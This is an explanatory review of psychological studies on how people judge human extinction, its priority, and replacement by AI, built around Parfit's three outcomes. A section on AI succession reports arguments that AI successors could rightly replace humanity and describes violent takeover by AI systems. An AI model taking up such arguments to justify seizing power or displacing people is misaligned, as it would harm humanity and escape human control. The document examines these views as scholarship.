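# How People Judge Human Extinction and Replacement by AI: The Psychological Evidence

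## The questions these studies ask, and the ideas behind them

Human extinction is the end of the human species. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether it would be bad, and why, but when Schubert, Caviola and Faber published *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), they knew of no earlier study of how bad ordinary people think it would be. Researchers have since asked the public how bad extinction would be, how much effort should go into preventing it, and whether a person matters more than an animal or a machine with the same capacity to suffer. They have less often asked about a future in which AI systems replace humanity. There is much less direct evidence on replacement than on extinction, and some of the conclusions people draw about it come from studies of other subjects.

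### Four questions

The most basic question is whether extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore".

People who say extinction is bad may be thinking only of the eight billion deaths, in which case a disaster that killed almost everyone would be almost as bad. A separate question is whether extinction is worse than other catastrophes, and by how much. Schubert and colleagues compare it with a near-extinction catastrophe, which kills most people but leaves enough alive for humanity to recover. They call extinction uniquely bad if going from near-extinction to extinction is worse than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction.

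In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked why people routinely put humans before animals. People might think that humans have richer mental lives, or they might simply favour their own species. Psychologists call the second motive speciesism, a term used here without criticism. To detect it, a researcher has to compare a human with a being whose welfare or mental capacity is equal.

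The fourth question is whether a good AI successor would make up for the loss of humanity. The answers to the other three questions do not settle this one. A person might consider a machine with feelings the equal of any human and still think it terrible for humanity to end. Someone else might favour humans over every animal, yet see intelligent machines as humanity's children and be content to leave them the world. Some philosophers also use "humanity" to include any intelligent descendants, even machines, so for them replacement by AI need not count as human extinction. Coleman and colleagues, however, asked the public about human beings.

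### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known way of separating the first two questions comes from the end of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best outcome and the war that kills everyone is the worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war that kills 99%, or the one between that war and the war that kills everyone.

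With eight billion people alive, the step from peace to the 99% war adds 7.92 billion deaths, and the step from there to extinction adds another 80 million. Parfit wrote that most people believe the first step is the greater one. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, explains this prediction by saying that most people will focus on the individuals who suffer and die.

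Parfit thought the step from killing 99% of people to killing everyone was "very much greater" than the step from peace to killing 99%. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we take civilisation to be 5,000 years old and scale the billion years down to a single day, its history so far lasts less than half a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild and humanity could live through the rest of that day, but a war that killed everyone would rule that out.

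The argument depends on the survivors recovering. If they could not, the 99% war would also destroy humanity's future, and killing the last 1% would make the outcome worse only roughly in proportion to the additional deaths. Schubert and colleagues therefore lowered the figure to 80% when they tested Parfit's prediction. Such a test can show whether Parfit was right about what most people believe, but not whether he was right that they are mistaken.

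### Three views of extinction

On one family of views, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves. A plague that killed everyone would be the worst plague possible because no other could kill more people, and the despair of those who knew that nobody would come after them might add to the harm. But the absence of people afterwards would not make it worse, because no one would be left to be harmed. If everybody freely decided not to have children and the last generation lived out its life in comfort, someone who holds this view would see nothing bad in the extinction.

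Parfit is among those who think extinction is bad partly because of what would be lost afterwards, and he described two groups who disagree about what that loss is. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness. They, like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would consider destroying mankind "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes", because it would remove nearly all the happiness there could ever be. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these would probably lie in future centuries. On either account, even a painless, voluntary extinction would be a disaster, though how large a disaster depends on how long and how good the future would have been. Neither account, as it stands, requires the happy or accomplished beings of the future to be human,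 so an advocate of AI successors can use either one.

A small number of thinkers hold that extinction would be good, or at least better than humanity continuing. Some believe that human life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Others object to the harm people do to animals and the rest of nature. Nearly all of them condemn killing and want humanity to end by people no longer having children. Someone with this outlook might not accept Parfit's ranking, since a world with no people could seem better to them than one with 80 million miserable survivors. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes these pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no creatures like us in the future, from technologists who would welcome human extinction if intelligent machines replaced us. Both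 groups might answer "good" on a survey about extinction, for nearly opposite reasons.

### Why equal concern can favour a successor

The most direct argument for an AI successor starts from the impartial welfare view, which holds that equal welfare counts equally, no matter who has it or whether their mind runs on neurons or chips. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and it is usually thought to require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Psychologists measure a closely related attitude called impartial beneficence, which Schubert and colleagues describe as the degree to which someone values maximising overall welfare, regardless of who receives it.

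*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that an AI that differed from humans in no morally relevant respect would deserve similar moral consideration. That gives no reason to prefer the AI, but if everyone's welfare counts equally, there would be a reason if machines could have more welfare than people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds, computer systems that have experiences, whose claims to resources might be superhumanly strong. They could be what the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* calls "super-beneficiaries", far better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and they could also multiply much faster. As an invented example, if the land and energy that keep one person at a welfare of 10 could keep five digital minds at 20 each, an impartial sum would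 give 10 for the person and 100 for the digital minds.

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017) argues that humanity ought to arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial creatures, which could do more with finite resources. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, but without human afflictions such as ageing and cruelty. He argues that if we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even when our choice changes who will be born. He compares this with a principle most people already accept, that we should not enrich ourselves a little by doing far greater harm to later generations, as with global warming. The people who suffer from a warmer climate may also owe their existence to the choices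 that caused it, and we still think those choices wrong. Shiller sees no good ground for accepting a duty not to worsen the future while denying any reason to improve it.

The change Shiller describes would come through generational replacement, or through humanity petering out, with each generation much smaller than the one before. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and does not say that anyone should be barred from having children.

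Readers can reject Shiller's argument at several points. Shiller concedes that a sceptic may deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. A sceptic may also say that humans have some value that nothing else can replace, or that we owe future generations rather little. Shiller even allows that readers may take the argument as a refutation of its own assumptions. The argument depends heavily on the principle about improving the future. Someone can count all existing welfare equally and still see no reason to create happier beings in place of human children.

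The philosopher John Danaher gives a reason other than welfare for accepting successors. He argues that "artificial offspring" could make present lives more meaningful. In his view, our lives get part of their meaning from the expectation that human-like lives will continue after we die, and robots with some human qualities might live such lives.

### What AI succession covers

AI succession is a future in which AI systems take humanity's place as the main inhabitants or rulers of the world, whether or not humans survive. An asteroid could cause extinction without succession. Succession could also occur without extinction, as in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, which describes a world of intelligent machines where some humans live on in something like a zoo or a reservation. A successionist is someone who thinks AI succession would be acceptable or good. According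 to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years.

People often use "succession" to mean quite different events. One is violent replacement, in which AI systems kill people or seize power by force. Another is gradual decline, in which humans matter less and less without anyone attacking them. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) treats this as the likelier course if AI displaces humanity. A third is voluntary handover, in which people decide to step aside. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes the reasoning behind it, which is that if AI is better than us at almost everything, standing in its way might seem parochial and selfish. Shiller proposes a handover, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. In practice, decline and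 handover could be hard to tell apart, because a society might give up one decision after another to machines, each time for a sensible reason, without choosing succession at any particular moment.

A survey respondent who hears "AI replaces humanity" and pictures killer robots will say it is bad without considering whether happy successors could make up for the loss. To study that question, researchers have to describe a replacement without violence. They also have to make clear whether the machines feel anything, since on the impartial welfare view a world of unfeeling machines is worth no more than an empty one.

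### Likelihood and expected value

How much to spend on preventing an outcome depends on how bad it would be, how likely it is, and how likely the spending is to help. The standard way to combine these is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and adding up the results. Coleman and colleagues give the example of choosing between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, compared with one for the safe choice, even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

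By the same reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, slightly reducing a small risk of it could be better than a guaranteed ordinary benefit. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as a benchmark for judging people's answers, without assuming that people reason this way. Alternatives to expected value include theories of rational choice that allow more risk aversion and precautionary principles written for catastrophes.

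### The kinds of evidence

A random-sample poll draws its respondents by chance from the whole population. If it has 1,000 respondents and most of the people approached agree to answer, the result will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true figure for the country. Psychologists more often use an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers whom a company pays to answer online surveys. Coleman and colleagues found their American participants through a panel called Prolific and their Chinese ones through Lucid. Volunteers may differ from their compatriots in age, education or interest in technology, and recruiting more of them does not correct this. Some also click through without reading, so researchers include attention checks to catch them. In the Chinese sample, 59 of 202 people failed, compared with 13 of 198 in the first American one.

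In a randomised experiment, chance decides which participants read which material. Schubert and colleagues divided 1,251 British volunteers into five groups. A control group, which served as the baseline, read about catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of people, and another group read about catastrophes that leave the same shares of people sterile. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in wording is the cause. That holds even when all the participants are paid volunteers, although their average answer is still a poor guide to national opinion. One weakness of these short invented scenarios, called vignettes, is that readers fill in whatever the text leaves out. For example, someone told that 80% of humanity dies may privately doubt that the rest would recover.

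Researchers often measure two things in the same people and report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the two move together. In a sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between how good people expected the future to be and how bad they judged extinction. People who expect a better future may see more to lose, or people who are fond of humanity may tend to hold both opinions, with neither causing the other. To test whether one opinion causes the other, researchers have to change one and measure the other. In their next study, Schubert and colleagues told some randomly chosen participants that the future would be wonderful if humanity survived.

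## Surveys on whether extinction would be bad and how much priority it deserves

The fullest evidence on what ordinary people think about human extinction comes from five studies that Coleman and colleagues ran between July 2022 and March 2024, with 2,147 participants in total. Three were surveys, of 185 Americans, 143 people in China and another 251 Americans. The other two were experiments, with 1,000 and 568 Americans, in which the researchers tried to change how much priority people give to preventing extinction. The main earlier source is a questionnaire that Schubert and colleagues gave to 183 Americans as the first study in their 2019 paper.

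Coleman's participants all came from opt-in panels. Even random samples of 143 or 185 people would have a margin of error of plus or minus seven or eight percentage points. The Chinese sample also excluded the 29% of recruits who failed the attention check, and people who read questions carefully may think differently from those who skim them. Better American figures should come from ORI's *The End of the World*, a project with nationally representative surveys that the National Science Foundation is funding until April 2028.

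### Whether it would be bad

Coleman and colleagues asked participants whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, good, or neither. In their first American survey, 68.6% answered bad, 24.9% neither, and 6.5% good. The results were almost the same among Chinese participants (69.9%, 21.0% and 9.1%) and in a new American sample 20 months later (66.1%, 27.1% and 6.8%). Some participants may have answered "neither" because they concluded that nobody would be left to be harmed, and others because they had no opinion.

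Schubert and colleagues gave participants only two options, "bad" and "not bad", and 143 of 183 (78%) chose "bad". Taken literally, "not bad" includes both "good" and "neither", so the same opinions should produce the same share of "bad" answers in either format. The share was about ten points higher without a middle option, probably because some people who lean only slightly towards "bad" choose the middle when they can. But the surveys were done years apart with different people, and in samples this small a ten-point gap is only just larger than chance would produce.

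Coleman's second American survey allows a better comparison because the same 251 people answered in two formats. About 166 of them chose "bad" from the three options. About 185 then rated extinction above the middle of a scale from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"), so at least 19 people gave it a rating on the bad side of the scale after not choosing "bad" the first time. The average rating was 5.56, close to the 5.61 that Schubert and colleagues got with a slightly different seven-point scale. A clear majority of these volunteers probably think extinction would be bad, but the size of that majority ranges from two thirds to four fifths depending on the question.

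Coleman's participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two go beyond the deaths themselves, so people do care about what would be lost afterwards when a researcher lists it, though they might not think of it unprompted. In Schubert's sample, more optimistic people judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.32). People who thought that an additional happy person makes the world better were also more likely to find extinction bad, but that correlation was weaker (0.22), and the average participant was close to neutral on that question.

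Most of Coleman's participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering. They were about evenly split on whether it would be sudden or gradual. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both were bad. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people in the UK named the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without being given any suggestions. Most named climate change (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI. If someone calls extinction bad while picturing a nuclear war, we can't infer what they think of a peaceful handover to machines.

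### When people expect it, and how likely they think it is

Researchers first surveyed people about when humanity would end, and only later about whether that would be bad. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reported a web survey of 572 people from 24 countries. The median respondent associated the word "future" with a point ten years away, and respondents' ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reported another web survey, in which 45% of almost 600 people believed that humans would become extinct. Many of them thought this could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others said 5,000 years or more. Secular respondents were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Older people were also more likely to expect it, as were those who thought humans have little control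 over their future and those who found it easier to imagine possible futures.

Only 3.1% of Tonn's respondents gave a time frame of 100 years or less, according to Coleman and colleagues. Their own participants seemed far more worried. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in both American surveys and 15% in China, and about three quarters of each sample put it at 1% or higher. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China, but the difference between the countries could have been due to chance. The averages were much higher than the medians, between 15% and 23%, because some people gave very high estimates.

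These results can be reconciled because Tonn asked for a date and Coleman asked for a probability. Someone whose best guess for when extinction will happen is the year 3000 can consistently think there is a 5% chance of it happening by 2100.

The exact wording of the question matters too. The social psychologist Matthew Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation, or even its transformation into something better. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, asked about two of these separately. In early 2013 they surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with quotas to match each country's mix of ages, sexes and regions. Of these, 54% saw at least a 50% chance that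 "our existing way of life" would end within 100 years, but only 24% saw at least a 50% chance that humans would be "wiped out". The answer scale ran from 0 to 10, with 0 meaning "no chance, almost no chance", so someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand could not choose anything between 0 and 1.

Coleman's 5% looks close to expert opinion. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave a median of 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median matched the 5% among Coleman's Americans.

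But the agreement disappeared when the institute asked again in a different format. It showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1-in-X" instead of as a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. Asking for a percentage encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Seeing a list of very rare events probably pushes answers lower. With a gap that large, neither figure can be taken as the public's real estimate.

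Other answers from the graduates suggest that many had not checked whether their estimates were consistent. Williams, writing with the institute, reports that their median date for human extinction was the year 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. Yet their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, a total that would be reached in about 70 years at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, long before 2500. The two medians may reflect different people's answers, so each respondent's own estimates may still have been consistent.

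### High priority alone, low priority in a list

Coleman and colleagues asked in their first American survey whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 62.7% of respondents agreed. Their median estimate was that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks, and their median answer for what it should spend was 11%, roughly the share it now spends on health care.

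These questions did not require respondents to weigh preventing extinction against other priorities. A person could agree that preventing extinction should come first and also agree that curing cancer should. If the researchers had also asked what share of world income should go to schools, hospitals and the poor, the answers might have added up to more than 100%.

In the second American survey, participants ranked eight issues from most to least important, and preventing extinction came sixth on average.

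| Issue | Average place |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Extinction came sixth, but participants disagreed about where to rank it more than about anything else on the list. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 2.73, compared with 1.55 for healthcare. If participants had spread their rankings of extinction evenly over all eight places, the figure would have been 2.29. The larger spread means that many people placed it near the top or the bottom, and fewer placed it in the middle. Few participants may therefore hold the average view, that extinction is a little less important than law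 and order.

Schubert and colleagues also asked for a comparison and got the opposite result. Their participants thought it more important to fund work on reducing extinction risk than to fund other areas of government, including schools, health care and social security. The average was 5.43 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. The same participants felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented (6.01 out of 7) and that they had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69). Perhaps answering a questionnaire mostly about extinction made them focus on the subject. People may also find it easier to favour extinction prevention over "other areas of government" in general than over specific problems such as poverty and homelessness.

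Coleman's own two experiments conflict in the same way. Both included a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risks), and the current issues in both were healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. Both control groups were Americans from the same panel, so they should have given similar answers. But the control group averaged +0.54 in January 2023, slightly in favour of extinction prevention, and −0.68 in March, slightly in favour of current issues. The difference is far too large to be chance.

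In January, participants answered just after reading about a risk that would certainly kill the entire world's population if it happened, and they estimated its likelihood only at the end. In March, they estimated the likelihood first and did not read that scenario. Reading a vivid description just before the question may have led people to give extinction prevention a higher priority, though the studies were not designed to test this. Americans' answers to two nearly identical questionnaires fell on opposite sides of neutral, so no single result can settle whether the public would put extinction prevention ahead of ordinary social problems.

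### How likely extinction would have to be

Most people think extinction would be bad and put its chance at 1% or more, yet many of them rank it below other problems. Coleman and colleagues thought these people might not consider extinction likely enough, so they asked how likely it would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's very highest priority (the "required likelihood"). The median answer was 30% in the first American survey and 40% in China, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the control groups of the two later experiments, it was 20% and 22%. About 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese participants gave a required likelihood higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies that they don't think extinction is likely enough yet to be the top priority.

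The researchers find this puzzling because even a small chance of extinction means many expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths (0.05 × 8 billion), and the 30% threshold amounts to 2.4 billion. The median answers therefore imply that an expected loss of 400 million lives is too small to make preventing extinction the top priority, and that it would have to be six times as large. Coleman and colleagues write that many experts would give extinction prevention top priority at far lower probabilities.

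The exact percentages may not be reliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format, an estimate of 5% became 1 in 15 million, so a threshold of 30% might also shrink a great deal. Comparing the threshold with the estimate is safer, because each person gave both as percentages. Most people put the threshold higher.

In the first American survey, 62.7% of participants agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71.4% gave numbers implying that it should not be. Those shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of participants (63 of 185) must have contradicted themselves. They may have read "very highest priority" as "very important" when they agreed with the statement, but more literally when they had to give a number.

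### Two attempts to change people's minds

The surveys cannot show whether people's sense of priority depends on these numbers. To test this, Coleman and colleagues tried to change the numbers and checked whether the priorities changed too.

In the first experiment, 1,000 Americans were randomly divided into two groups. One group first considered a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a city of one million people at some point this century. They said how likely it would have to be for reducing the risk to become society's very highest priority. Both groups then answered the same question about a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the world. Asking about the city first was an idea from research on charitable giving, where starting with a small number is meant to make people notice how much bigger the large one is.

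Suppose someone would make saving a city of one million people the top priority only if its destruction were certain, for an expected loss of one million lives. In a world of eight billion people, extinction has the same expected loss at a probability of 1 in 8,000, so by that standard a 0.0125% risk of extinction would be enough to make preventing it the top priority.

The city question lowered people's thresholds, but not nearly that far. The median threshold for extinction was 20% in the control group and 9.5% among those who had thought about the city first, which still corresponds to 760 million expected deaths. In the control group, 75.1% of participants set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, compared with 62.7% in the city group. But when participants weighed extinction against the five social issues, the group averages were almost the same (+0.54 and +0.64), and chance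 could easily explain the difference.

Coleman and colleagues conclude that people do not mainly set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be to deserve priority. That may be right, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. The city question moved the threshold from above the participant's estimate to at or below it for only about one participant in eight. If each of those participants had raised their priority rating by a full point and nobody else had changed theirs, the average would have risen by 0.12. The actual difference was 0.10, which is consistent with no effect, but also with the small effect expected if those participants did adjust their priorities.

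In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, the researchers gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Participants learned to estimate how likely an event was and how much harm it would do, then multiply the two. One example was a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but could kill thousands of people if a community didn't prepare, so the possible harm justified preparing. Participants then solved three practice problems with feedback, and 85.4% got at least two right. The researchers told them to use this reasoning in the rest of the survey, which asked how likely extinction was, how likely it would have to be, and how much priority it deserved.

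The training was designed to show that unlikely disasters can deserve priority, but it had almost no effect on the answers it was meant to change. The median required likelihood was 22% without it and 20% with it, and the priority scores were −0.68 and −0.69. However, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 12% in the control group and 5% among the trained participants. As a result, more of the trained participants judged extinction less likely than their own threshold (77.0%, compared with 60.9% of the control group). Practice with small probabilities may simply have made them more willing to give low estimates.

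Coleman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the training failed. Participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction. They may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. Or their priorities may be fairly fixed, whatever numbers they give. The second explanation fits a threshold of 20% only if people think the loss is much smaller than the researchers do, or that little can be done about it. The training could not show whether either is true, because it taught people to multiply but left them to decide how bad extinction would be.

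Like ordinary people, specialists and superforecasters held on to their views when they discussed the risks for four months in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind. Fifteen minutes of training, or one question about a city, was perhaps too little to change people's views much.

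### Whether the respondents are being reasonable

Coleman and colleagues list several beliefs and values that they did not measure well and that might justify people's priorities, so these results may not reflect a failure to do arithmetic.

People may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk. In the first American survey, 92.4% said that humanity could take actions to reduce it "at least slightly", but a slight reduction may be worth very little. Suppose a billion dollars could either lower the chance of extinction by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point or save 10,000 people from disease. Counting only people alive today, the first option saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so the money should go to fighting disease. A threshold for how likely extinction has to be doesn't account for how much the risk can be reduced. Money may be better spent on a 0.1% risk that is cheap to remove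 than on a 30% risk that nobody can reduce. Participants thought governments could do a good deal if they wanted to (5.78 on a seven-point scale), and companies somewhat less (4.87), but they were not asked how much risk a given amount of money would remove. Some people may also believe that extinction is inevitable, so that preventing it this century only delays it.

Others may think that we owe more to people who are suffering now. Healthcare, poverty and education ranked highest, and all three concern people with certain and immediate needs. But extinction this century would also kill people who are already alive, including most of today's children if it came within a few decades. Even so, a 5% risk amounts to about 400 million expected deaths over the century, and about 60 million people already die every year, so this is less than seven years of current deaths. If we count only deaths,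 it is not obvious that such a risk should come before healthcare. The case for putting it first is much stronger if we include future generations and everything humanity might still achieve. These were among the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad, so their high thresholds are harder to defend on their own terms.

Expected value is also only one way to deal with risk. Someone who wants to be sure of doing some good may reasonably prefer a new clinic to a tiny reduction in the chance of a disaster. But a risk-averse person who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would give extinction more weight than expected value does, and some precautionary principles would put preventing catastrophe ahead of any ordinary benefit. We therefore need to know which attitude to risk people have before we can use it to justify a low priority for preventing extinction.

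Of these explanations, Coleman and colleagues focus most on the preference for helping people now. They did not examine it rigorously in these studies, which they call a notable limitation.

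## Experiments comparing extinction with a catastrophe that some people survive

Most survey participants called extinction bad, but they were not asked to compare it with a disaster that humanity could recover from. Schubert and colleagues had about 2,300 people in Britain and the United States make that comparison, using a version of Parfit's three outcomes. Most did not judge extinction uniquely bad unless they had read that humanity would have a wonderful future if it survived.

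### The task and the arithmetic

The researchers lowered Parfit's death toll from 99% to 80%, replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and changed "peace" to "no catastrophe" because people have warm feelings about the word "peace".

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Only those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater "in terms of badness": the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying (the first step), or the one between 80% and 100% dying (the last step).

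With eight billion people alive, the first step, from no deaths to 80% dead, adds 6.4 billion deaths. The last step, from 80% to everyone, adds 1.6 billion deaths and prevents every later life that the survivors would have made possible. Someone who counts only the deaths should therefore find the first step four times as bad as the last. With Parfit's 99% it would be 99 times as bad, so using 80% instead makes it easier to judge the last step worse.

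For someone who also counts later lives, which step is the larger loss depends on whether humanity recovers. Suppose the survivors have 26 million children a year for 200 years, a fifth of today's number, and the population then returns to its old size, with 130 million births a year. The first step, from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people, causes 6.4 billion deaths and prevents 20.8 billion births. The last step, from that catastrophe to extinction, adds 1.6 billion deaths and prevents 5.2 billion births during those 200 years and 130 million in every year after that. The last step becomes the larger loss about 160 years after the recovery, and the gap then grows by 13 billion lives a century. If the population stayed at a fifth of its old size, the first step would remain four times as bad however long humanity lasted.

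Schubert and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity could have at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives ahead of it. With that many, someone could value each future life at a millionth of a present one and still think the last step, from some survivors to none, is worse than the one before it. People who care mainly about the survival of the species or its culture can reach the same judgment without counting lives, because only the last step ends either one.

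### What people answered

In the British study, the control group read only the three outcomes. A second group read about zebras dying instead of people, and a third about people becoming unable to have children instead of dying. A fourth read the control text with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

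The table shows the percentage of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, first among those who were asked the key question and then among everyone in the group.

| What participants read | Britain, those asked | Britain, everyone | US, those asked | US, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| Zebras | 44% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |
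| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | 39% | 33% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 67% | 60% |

Parfit was therefore right about what most people believe. In a smaller study, 196 Oxford students read either the control text or the utopia text. Of those asked, 37% in the control group and 77% in the utopia group found extinction uniquely bad. Every change of text made a statistically significant difference except sterilisation in the American sample, which narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.059).

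### The people who did not get the question

The article reports percentages only of those who gave the expected ranking. In his talk, Schubert advised against reading much into the other rankings, because online surveys always attract some answers that are hard to understand. But leaving these people out can distort the comparison between groups. People ranked the outcomes after reading a randomly assigned text, so the text could affect who went on to the key question. In Britain, 10% of the zebra group gave a different ranking, compared with 22% of those who got the long-term reminder. Calculating the percentages from everyone in each group avoids this problem and gives the same overall pattern.

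Only the American sterilisation effect changes when the same statistical test includes everyone. It had just missed statistical significance and now reaches it (p = 0.04). The effect is probably real, but only about half as large as in Britain.

The percentages for all participants count people who did not get the question as not finding extinction uniquely bad. That is correct for someone who thinks extinction would be better than leaving a few miserable survivors, but wrong for someone who thinks the planet would benefit from losing 80% of humanity but that losing all of it would be terrible. Even if all 44 people left out of the British control group held the second view, 37% of the group would have found extinction uniquely bad, still a minority.

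The Oxford result is less certain, because a third of the control group (34 of 99) gave an unexpected ranking. The share of the control group that found extinction uniquely bad could be anywhere from 24% to 59%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the unexpected rankings, since only 15% of the utopia group gave one, and the difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps some students in the control group thought the survivors would be better off dead, and fewer in the utopia group did because they had read that the survivors' descendants would flourish.

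### Sympathy for the victims and neglect of the future

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims, whose number is not so different in the two catastrophes, and neglect what would happen afterwards. To make people focus less on the victims, they asked about zebras instead of humans, and about sterilisation instead of death. Both changes had the predicted effect, but there are other possible explanations. People are used to hearing about wild animals as species in need of conservation, so they may value zebras mainly as a species and humans mainly as individuals. Sterilising everyone, unlike sterilising most people, would also harm living people by leaving the last generation to grow old with nobody younger to look after it.

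53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans who answered the key question about sterilisation still thought the first step was worse, although nobody was killed in that scenario. They may have been counting the people who could not have children, which gives the same four-to-one ratio.

The long-term reminder is better evidence for neglect. It contained little that participants could not have worked out themselves, yet it raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Part of the rise may have come from people who had doubted that humanity could recover, or who took "please remember to consider" as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even right after reading the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans chose the first step, so forgetting about the future cannot be the whole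 explanation.

The utopia text had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once, any of which could have changed people's minds. It made recovery certain, the future very long, and life better "in every conceivable way". It also added the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture to the extinction outcome. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, compared the text to "leading the witness", though it accepted that people are at least not extremely resistant to the argument. Schubert himself called it "a very strong manipulation" and said that a weaker version might persuade fewer people.

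The quality of the future probably does affect people's judgments, because they don't expect a utopia when nobody mentions one. In an earlier study that Schubert described to an audience, participants thought the future would be slightly worse than the present. The 183 Americans in the 2019 questionnaire expected it to be only a little better (4.48, where 4 meant "about as good"). To isolate the effect of quality, researchers would have to tell all participants that recovery was certain and the future would be long, and vary only how good life would be.

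In both large samples, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Each extra point was associated with about 16% higher odds of that judgment in Britain and 23% in the United States. (The article gives the British odds ratio as 1.6, but the coefficient printed beside it implies 1.16.) This correlation does not show that thinking harder changes anyone's answer, because people who score well may also differ in education or in how optimistic they are about technology.

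### People who work on the problem

Schubert and colleagues also gave the task to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited these participants through the social media groups and newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the control group, 24 of the 28 people who got the key question (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 35 of 37 (95%) in the utopia group. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

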